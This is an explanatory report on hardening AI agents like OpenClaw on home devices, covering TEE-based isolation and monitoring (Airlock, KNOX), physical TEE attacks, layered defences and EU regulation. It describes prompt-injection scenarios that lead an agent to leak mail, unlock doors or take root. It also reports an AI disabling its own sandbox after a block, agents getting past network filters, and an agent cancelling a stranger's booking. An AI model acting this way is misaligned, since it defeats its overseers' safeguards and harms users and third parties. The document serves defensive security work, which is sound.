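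These percentages are only a rough guide to real devices. The Radxa board has no hardware to check which world a block of memory belongs to, so the tests couldn't measure the overhead of those checks. They probably also left out the overhead of memory encryption, which Kuhne and colleagues expect to slow every memory access. The tests covered only the exchange between agent and model, with no third-party application. Owners can't install OpenCCA for protection in the meantime, because it doesn't offer real CCA's security guarantees (*RealmEye*, 2026).

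AgenTEE protects the companies' secrets better than the user's conversations. The app that takes the user's requests runs in the normal world, so malware that controls the phone could read both the requests and the answers. AgenTEE assumes that users trust their own devices and leaves more complicated cases out of scope. It also excludes leaks through the processor's caches and physical attacks, including electromagnetic ones.

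A prompt injection works the same way inside a realm as outside it. If instructions in an email cause the agent to forward private files, the agent sends them using its own legitimate access. The attestation report is still correct, because the device is running the software it should.

### A supervisor in a separate realm

Airlock, from some of the same researchers and colleagues at Microsoft, addresses part of this problem. It puts the agent and a supervisor in separate realms, and the agent can reach files and the internet only through the supervisor, which checks every request against the user's rules. This holds even if an attacker controls the agent's whole virtual machine, including its kernel.

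The agent holds only fake access tokens, which Airlock's supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests. Vercel and Docker also keep keys outside the sandbox, but their proxies run on the host, whereas the host can't access Airlock's supervisor. The supervisor also copies its log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It opens each new encrypted web connection only after that service has recorded it, so an attacker who later takes over the supervisor can't erase the records of earlier connections.

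In tests of a prototype on a Radxa board, file performance fell by less than 15%, while network throughput between the two realms fell by 51% to 70%. The researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks. Airlock, like an egress allowlist, doesn't prevent misuse of permitted services.

### Physical attacks on server TEEs

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers. It came weeks after two other attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers built a device for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts and placed it between a server's memory module and its slot (Chuang, Seto et al., *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

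The device records encrypted data on its way to and from memory. These servers always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. For example, a program signing a message may first write a table of 16 values to memory, then read entries in an order that depends on its secret key. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the program writes it, and later recognises which one the program reads. Each read reveals four bits of the key.

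Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. The key let them sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation check while running AI programs outside any TEE. A user who sends passwords or model weights only after a successful check could therefore still send them to an attacker.

Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, uses a similar device to make several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, and extracts secrets that way. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a full repair requires new hardware and that waiting for one is "not realistic as of 2026". Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, states that the system's security model trusts whoever physically hosts the machine.

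That assumption is reasonable for a guarded data centre but not for a stolen phone or a hub in a rented flat. It is weakest when a company wants to keep its model secret from the device's owner, who can open the device and work on it for months. Some services now check that a server is in a known data centre, but this does not help with devices meant to be kept at home.

No one seems to have shown these attacks on a CCA device. Phones and small boards usually have their memory soldered in place, which makes it harder to insert a recording device. Kuhne and colleagues rely on an Arm feature that detects altered or outdated memory, but chip makers can leave it out. The feature should help against attacks that tamper with memory, but an attacker who only records memory traffic could still learn something if the chip always encrypts the same data in the same way.

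### KNOX

TEEs can also produce evidence of what an agent did. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a sandbox that is meant to let regulators check an agent's behaviour without seeing the model's weights. Regulators may need to test a company's AI system before it goes on sale, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up arrangements for such tests but doesn't specify the technology. The sandbox runs on a server with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, not on an edge device.

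KNOX uses one model to plan a task and another to carry it out. The planner receives only the user's request and runs before the agent reads any outside text. It lists the exact expected tool calls, the system calls they need, the laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. A monitor then compares each action with this list and blocks any that doesn't match. KNOX links the records of all actions in a hash chain and signs the result, so a regulator can detect a missing or altered entry.

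The researchers simulated 40 applications, such as Gmail and Slack, and tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The monitor blocked every unplanned tool call and allowed every planned one, as an exact comparison should. Because the simulated tools returned only placeholder answers, the test doesn't show how much useful work the monitor would block when an agent has to change its plan, for instance because a file has an unexpected name.

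The monitor can't observe system calls made inside a tool, so these were harder to control. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden actions. Adding Linux's seccomp and Landlock restrictions raised this to 100%. But the attestation report doesn't directly prove that KNOX installed those restrictions for a particular task, a gap left for later work.

For legal rules, KNOX uses another language model to check whether an action complies with European data-protection law or the US law on health records. KNOX blocked all the illegal disclosures by two of the tested models but only 81.8% of those by Gemma 3 12B. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of legal disclosures.

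The checks and records added less than 1% to the running time. This excludes the overhead of running the models in a TEE, which was less than 7% in earlier tests.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could have blocked network calls that a task doesn't need, and so contained agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. That would work for a task with a predictable plan, but ExploitGym's agents had to find attacks by trial and error, so no planner could have listed their commands in advance.

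KNOX also excludes physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the company under inspection owns the server. A company that wanted to deceive a regulator could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge the evidence. Running the test in a data centre that the company doesn't control would make this much harder.

According to the KNOX paper, the system should be able to run on Arm's CCA too. A home version would also need a GPU with its own TEE, and the planner would have to predict every step of a household agent's work.

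## Hardening an agent on a weakly secured device

No small board with working CCA is on sale yet, so the owner of a weakly secured device has to rely on simpler measures. Most are cheap, and the most useful ones limit what the agent can reach rather than strengthen its sandbox.

In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) consider agents like OpenClaw insecure by default because they combine reading untrusted text, acting without waiting for approval, loading add-ons, and often having access to files and credentials. The Kubernetes design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* relies on a similar rule, that serious harm usually requires untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to send data out or change something, all in the same session. An assistant that reads email can't avoid untrusted input, so its owner has to restrict the other two.

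### The measures in order

No one seems to have measured how much risk each measure removes on a home device, so ranking them takes some judgement.

A separate device that holds nothing valuable probably gives the most protection for its cost. An attacker who takes full control of it gets only what is on it, whichever flaw they used. OpenClaw's setup guide *Raspberry Pi* lists the hardware at $35 to $80. A separate user account on an existing computer is free, but a kernel flaw can undo its protection, and so can giving the account root or Docker access.

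The next step is to keep credentials away from the agent, because even on a board with no other data on it, an agent can do a lot of damage with its owner's email login. A separate program can hold the login, much as Vercel's and Docker's proxies hold keys, and give the agent only the messages it asks for.

Credentials should also expire quickly, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. An ordinary password works until its owner changes it. When OpenClaw sends coding work to temporary rented machines, it gives each machine credentials that last ten minutes. Expiry helps less while the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent can keep getting new credentials.

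A credential can be too broad even if it works for only one service. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, describes an agent that was booking a gym class for its user. The gym's system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's. A sandbox would not have stopped this, because the agent was supposed to have access to the booking system.

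Keeping Docker's control socket and the host's folders out of the sandbox takes only a few minutes. The owner can copy a file in and the result out, so the agent never has write access to the original. Someone should still check the result before another program opens it.

If the agent runtime listens only on the local interface, the kernel ignores connection attempts from other machines. OpenClaw recommends opening the control page from a laptop through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login to the board. An ordinary OpenClaw installation already listens only locally, so this measure takes no extra work unless the owner uses one of the container images.

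Restricting outgoing traffic takes more work. Besides an egress allowlist, the owner can use a filter that checks each request. Such a filter could let the agent set the heating to 20 degrees but not to 35.

An agent can also get around a network filter through its model provider. CoSAI reports tests in which models behind a restricted proxy contacted other sites through the provider's search and page-fetching functions. Owners who don't need those functions should switch them off. The filter is safer on the router than on the agent's board, where an attacker with root can remove it, but many home routers can't filter by site name.

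Automatic kernel updates shorten the patch gap only if the board also restarts. OpenClaw's Raspberry Pi guide includes one update during installation but doesn't cover automatic updates, so the owner has to set them up. CoSAI recommends setting a deadline for installing patches and naming a substitute protection for anything that can't meet it. At home, this could mean restarting within a day of an update and disconnecting the agent when a serious flaw has no fix.

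Disabling unused kernel features, such as modules the board doesn't need, comes late in the hardening order because it can break programs in confusing ways. Turning off Bluetooth is easier. OpenClaw suggests doing so to save memory, and this also removes a service that people nearby could attack.

Off-device logging sends each entry to another machine immediately, where the agent can't change or delete it. The most useful entries record refused requests and attempts to change the sandbox's settings. Logs come last because they don't block anything and help only if somebody reads them. CoSAI notes that when Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during tests, those organisations hadn't noticed.

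Two other free measures help against side channels: turning off streaming, and keeping the board where visitors can't reach it.

### An email assistant on a Raspberry Pi

Suppose a household runs OpenClaw and Home Assistant on one Raspberry Pi 4. The agent reads the owner's email, reports deliveries over Telegram and switches appliances on request. A cloud model does the reasoning, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off, as it is by default. Home Assistant runs in a Docker container, and the agent runs under the owner's everyday account, which can use Docker to manage that container. The agent also has the login for the owner's main mailbox and an access token that controls every device in Home Assistant.

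A fake delivery notice arrives with hidden instructions, and the model follows them. The agent can search the mailbox for password-reset messages, which could give it access to the owner's other accounts. It can unlock the front door, and it can read the keys and past conversations that OpenClaw stores in the account's home folder. Docker gives it root, so it can install a program that survives a restart and attacks other devices in the house.

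To harden this setup, the owner buys a second Raspberry Pi for the agent and leaves Home Assistant on the first. A small program on the first board keeps the Home Assistant access token. It accepts up to 30 requests an hour to turn six lamps and a fan on or off. The owner's mail provider forwards messages from two couriers and a school to a new mailbox, which the agent can read but not send from.

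On the second board, OpenClaw runs under its own account, with its sandbox on and Docker in rootless mode. The board has no folders from other machines, installs updates every night and sends its logs to the first board. Its firewall allows connections only to the switching program, the new mailbox, the model provider, Telegram and the update servers. The first board handles DNS lookups and resolves only the names of those destinations.

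| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read and send from the whole mailbox | Read messages from three senders |
| Appliances | Every device, including the door lock | Six lamps and a fan |
| OpenClaw's stored keys | All of them | None from inside the sandbox |
| Host | Root, through Docker | Root only with a further flaw |
| Other home devices | Any that accept a connection | Only the switching program, unless the attacker gains root |

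The same email can still do some harm. A courier's notice can include text that a stranger wrote, so accepting mail only from chosen senders doesn't rule out prompt injection. The agent can then leak the forwarded messages through a permitted service. OpenClaw warns that an agent with the messaging tool can by default write to other conversations and chat services, so the owner should limit it to one conversation. The agent might also save the hidden instructions in its memory and follow them again later.

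OpenClaw's gateway runs outside the sandbox and holds the keys for Telegram and the model provider. An attacker who takes it over through a flaw in its code gets both keys, although a spending limit on the model account would cap the bill. If the attacker can also exploit a kernel flaw, they can become root, remove the firewall and try to attack the first board. A thief can still take the storage card.

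### What each measure protects against

In the table, "stops" means that a measure closes the usual route when the owner applies it correctly.

| Measure | Configuration mistake | Kernel flaw | Trusted-program bypass | Permitted-service bypass | Cache leak | Traffic leak | Physical leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate device | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect |
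| Narrow credentials outside the sandbox | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| No control socket or host folders | Stops | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Local listening only | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Restricted outgoing traffic | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
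| Automatic kernel updates | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Unused kernel features off | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Logs off the device | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Streaming off | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
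| Board out of visitors' reach | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops |

Some of these entries are debatable. A separate device stops cache leaks between the agent and the owner's other programs because they no longer share a processor, but a malicious add-on running on the same board could still spy on a local model. The device has no clear effect on physical leaks, since a small board holds less data than a laptop but is easier to measure or steal.

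Removing the control socket and host folders corrects two of the most damaging configuration mistakes, though privileged mode would be just as dangerous. Removing host folders also reduces cache leaks through a shared folder of models. Kernel updates reduce but don't eliminate the risk from kernel flaws, since attackers had a working exploit for Dirty Frag before a fix was available.

A traffic filter limits where an attacker can send stolen data, but it doesn't prevent a takeover. If the filter runs on the device itself, it helps least against an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw. An owner who spots an attack in the logs can shorten it by revoking a credential, but logs rarely record side-channel attacks.

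### Guidance written for larger systems

Much of the published guidance assumes that an attacker may already control the agent. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping the sandbox's settings out of the agent's reach, and cites a case in which Claude Code turned off its own sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes tool misuse, leaked credentials, compromised add-ons and poisoned memory. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises another entry as agents running unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". The security company Aikido explains OWASP's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a limited task.

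OWASP's list applies to a home agent as well as to a company's, but it is more useful for spotting what an owner has forgotten than for deciding how to set up a board. None of its ten entries is devoted to side channels or late patches. The two more detailed guides often assume equipment or staff that a household doesn't have:

| Advice | Source | What a small device may lack | A simpler version |
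|---|---|---|---|
| Run generated code under gVisor or in a microVM | *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, CoSAI | Memory or processor features | A separate board |
| Issue a new credential for each task | CoSAI | A server that issues and revokes them | A narrow access token that the owner can revoke |
| Check every request at a central gateway | *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | Memory, and someone to write the rules | A small program with a fixed list |
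| Send risky actions to an engineer for approval | *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | Staff on call | No access to the riskiest actions |
| Compare security alerts across many runs | CoSAI | Monitoring software and staff | A phone alert for refused requests |

The Kubernetes design is the least suited to a weakly secured device. It relies on the host's kernel, to a degree that depends on the chosen sandbox, and an old board's kernel may be missing a year of fixes. The design also has no published measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent down.

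Still, some of its ideas work without a cluster. One is to have the agent propose changes and a person carry them out. For example, a household agent could draft email replies for the owner to send. The design also includes a rehearsed procedure for shutting off an agent by revoking its credentials, which works at home if the owner keeps a list of them.

Even the simpler versions may be too much for the smallest hardware. Li and colleagues list 31 agents similar to OpenClaw, two of which run on ESP32 microcontrollers. These chips don't run Linux, so advice about containers, system-call filters and kernel modules doesn't apply to them. Their owners can still limit credentials and network access.

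### The EU's rules for connected devices

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act could help people who will never harden a device themselves, because it places duties on manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

For agents on weakly secured devices, the EU Cyber Resilience Act's rules on updates matter most. The Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", as quoted in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025). Automatic security updates must be on by default, and the Act's annex on cyberresilienceact.eu requires manufacturers to explain how to turn them off. National authorities will monitor how long manufacturers support their products, according to the Act's text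 on EUR-Lex.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*). Flaws found only in good-faith research are exempt, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, so manufacturers would not have to report many of the flaws that researchers have found in agents.

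The technical standards are running late. The first, which sets general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* reports that final drafts for 17 kinds of product, including smart-home assistants, were ready in August. Each still needed formal approval and a listing in the EU's Official Journal before manufacturers could use it to show compliance.

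The Act will do little for boards already in people's homes. Apart from the reporting duty, it covers products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. It also places lighter duties on organisations that support free software intended for commercial use. According to Mondaq, however, a company that supplies such software as part of its business may count as a manufacturer. The rules for an agent like OpenClaw may therefore depend on who supplies it and how.

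Cloud services count only if the manufacturer designed them, or had them designed, for one of the product's functions. A remote-control service for a smart lock would qualify, but a model that the agent's maker buys access to probably would not. If someone installs a free agent on a board and connects it to a lock, the three suppliers may each have duties for their own part, but nobody may have duties for the combination.

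### What hardening costs the owner

A hardened agent can do less. For example, the agent on the second Raspberry Pi can't answer an email or let in a neighbour who has forgotten the key. In *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, digitalknk warns that new restrictions can break chat connections or lock out a device the owner forgot was paired, and recommends backing up first and testing after each change.

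Approval prompts let an agent keep more of its abilities, but they depend on someone reading them. If an agent asks for permission 40 times a day and nearly all the requests are harmless, the owner may well start approving them without looking. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list a related risk, in which an agent's confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. The prompt should therefore show the exact action as well as the agent's reason for it.

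According to NVIDIA, its OpenShell software prompts the operator to approve every destination that isn't already allowed, and each approval lasts for one session. This is safer than permanent approval, but the operator may have to approve the same destination again the next day. NVIDIA's package for OpenClaw avoids some prompts by allowing GitHub and Telegram from the start, though stolen data could also leave through either service. For most households, it is probably better to remove the agent's dangerous abilities and reserve prompts for rare actions.

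Maintenance is harder for people who aren't administrators, because the software can change long after they chose their settings. OpenClaw's security audit warns about owners who assume that commands still run in the sandbox after the default has changed. If an owner requires the sandbox but hasn't set one up, OpenClaw now makes the command fail instead of running it on the host.

CoSAI recommends testing a sandbox before each run, partly because models in one test found a gap that the builders of a system-call filter had missed. A household could do a simpler test after every update by telling the agent to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden site. If either attempt succeeds, the owner knows something has changed. Passing doesn't prove the sandbox is secure, but the test takes a minute and requires no knowledge of Linux.

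### Running the agent in the cloud

An owner who can't keep a device patched could pay to run the agent in a managed cloud sandbox, where the provider updates the host's kernel, often isolates each customer in a microVM, and can delete the whole machine after a task. Hostile code there has no direct access to the home network, and a visitor to the home can't take physical side-channel measurements of the processor.

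An agent's setup can limit what the cloud holds, as OpenClaw's does with the rented machines it uses for coding work. According to OpenClaw, each machine keeps no permanent key for a model, GitHub or a cloud account. It receives only part of the conversation for each turn and saves no transcript, while the full record stays on the owner's gateway. An attacker who takes over the machine can still misuse the current task, but has little else to steal.

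Moving the whole agent to the cloud gives the provider much more. E2B's *Deploy OpenClaw* shows how to start the OpenClaw gateway in an E2B sandbox. Its sample code puts the owner's OpenAI key inside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent may be able to read it. The code also sets a one-hour time limit, but a home assistant has to run all day. The assistant also needs a connection into the house to switch a lamp, so the owner would have to open a route through the router or depend on a manufacturer's cloud service.

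The strongest argument against cloud execution is privacy. Raspberry Pi recommends local models to keep data private, reduce delays and avoid fees. But OpenClaw advises against running models on a Raspberry Pi because even small ones are too slow to be useful. The chatbot in AgenTEE's tests on a Radxa board was also slow.

Most people with an agent on a small board therefore already send their emails and requests to a model provider. Running the agent in the cloud would add a second company, which could hold files, passwords and a record of when people are at home. The privacy argument against the cloud is stronger for someone whose computer can run a capable model, because their messages might otherwise never leave the house. European owners also can't count on the Cyber Resilience Act to cover a rented sandbox, since standalone cloud services generally fall outside it (Mondaq).

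The choice can depend on the task. Building a stranger's software project involves running unknown code and needs few private files, so a temporary cloud machine suits it well. Reading email and turning appliances on and off require private data and a connection to the house, so a separate board at home is usually better if somebody will keep it updated.
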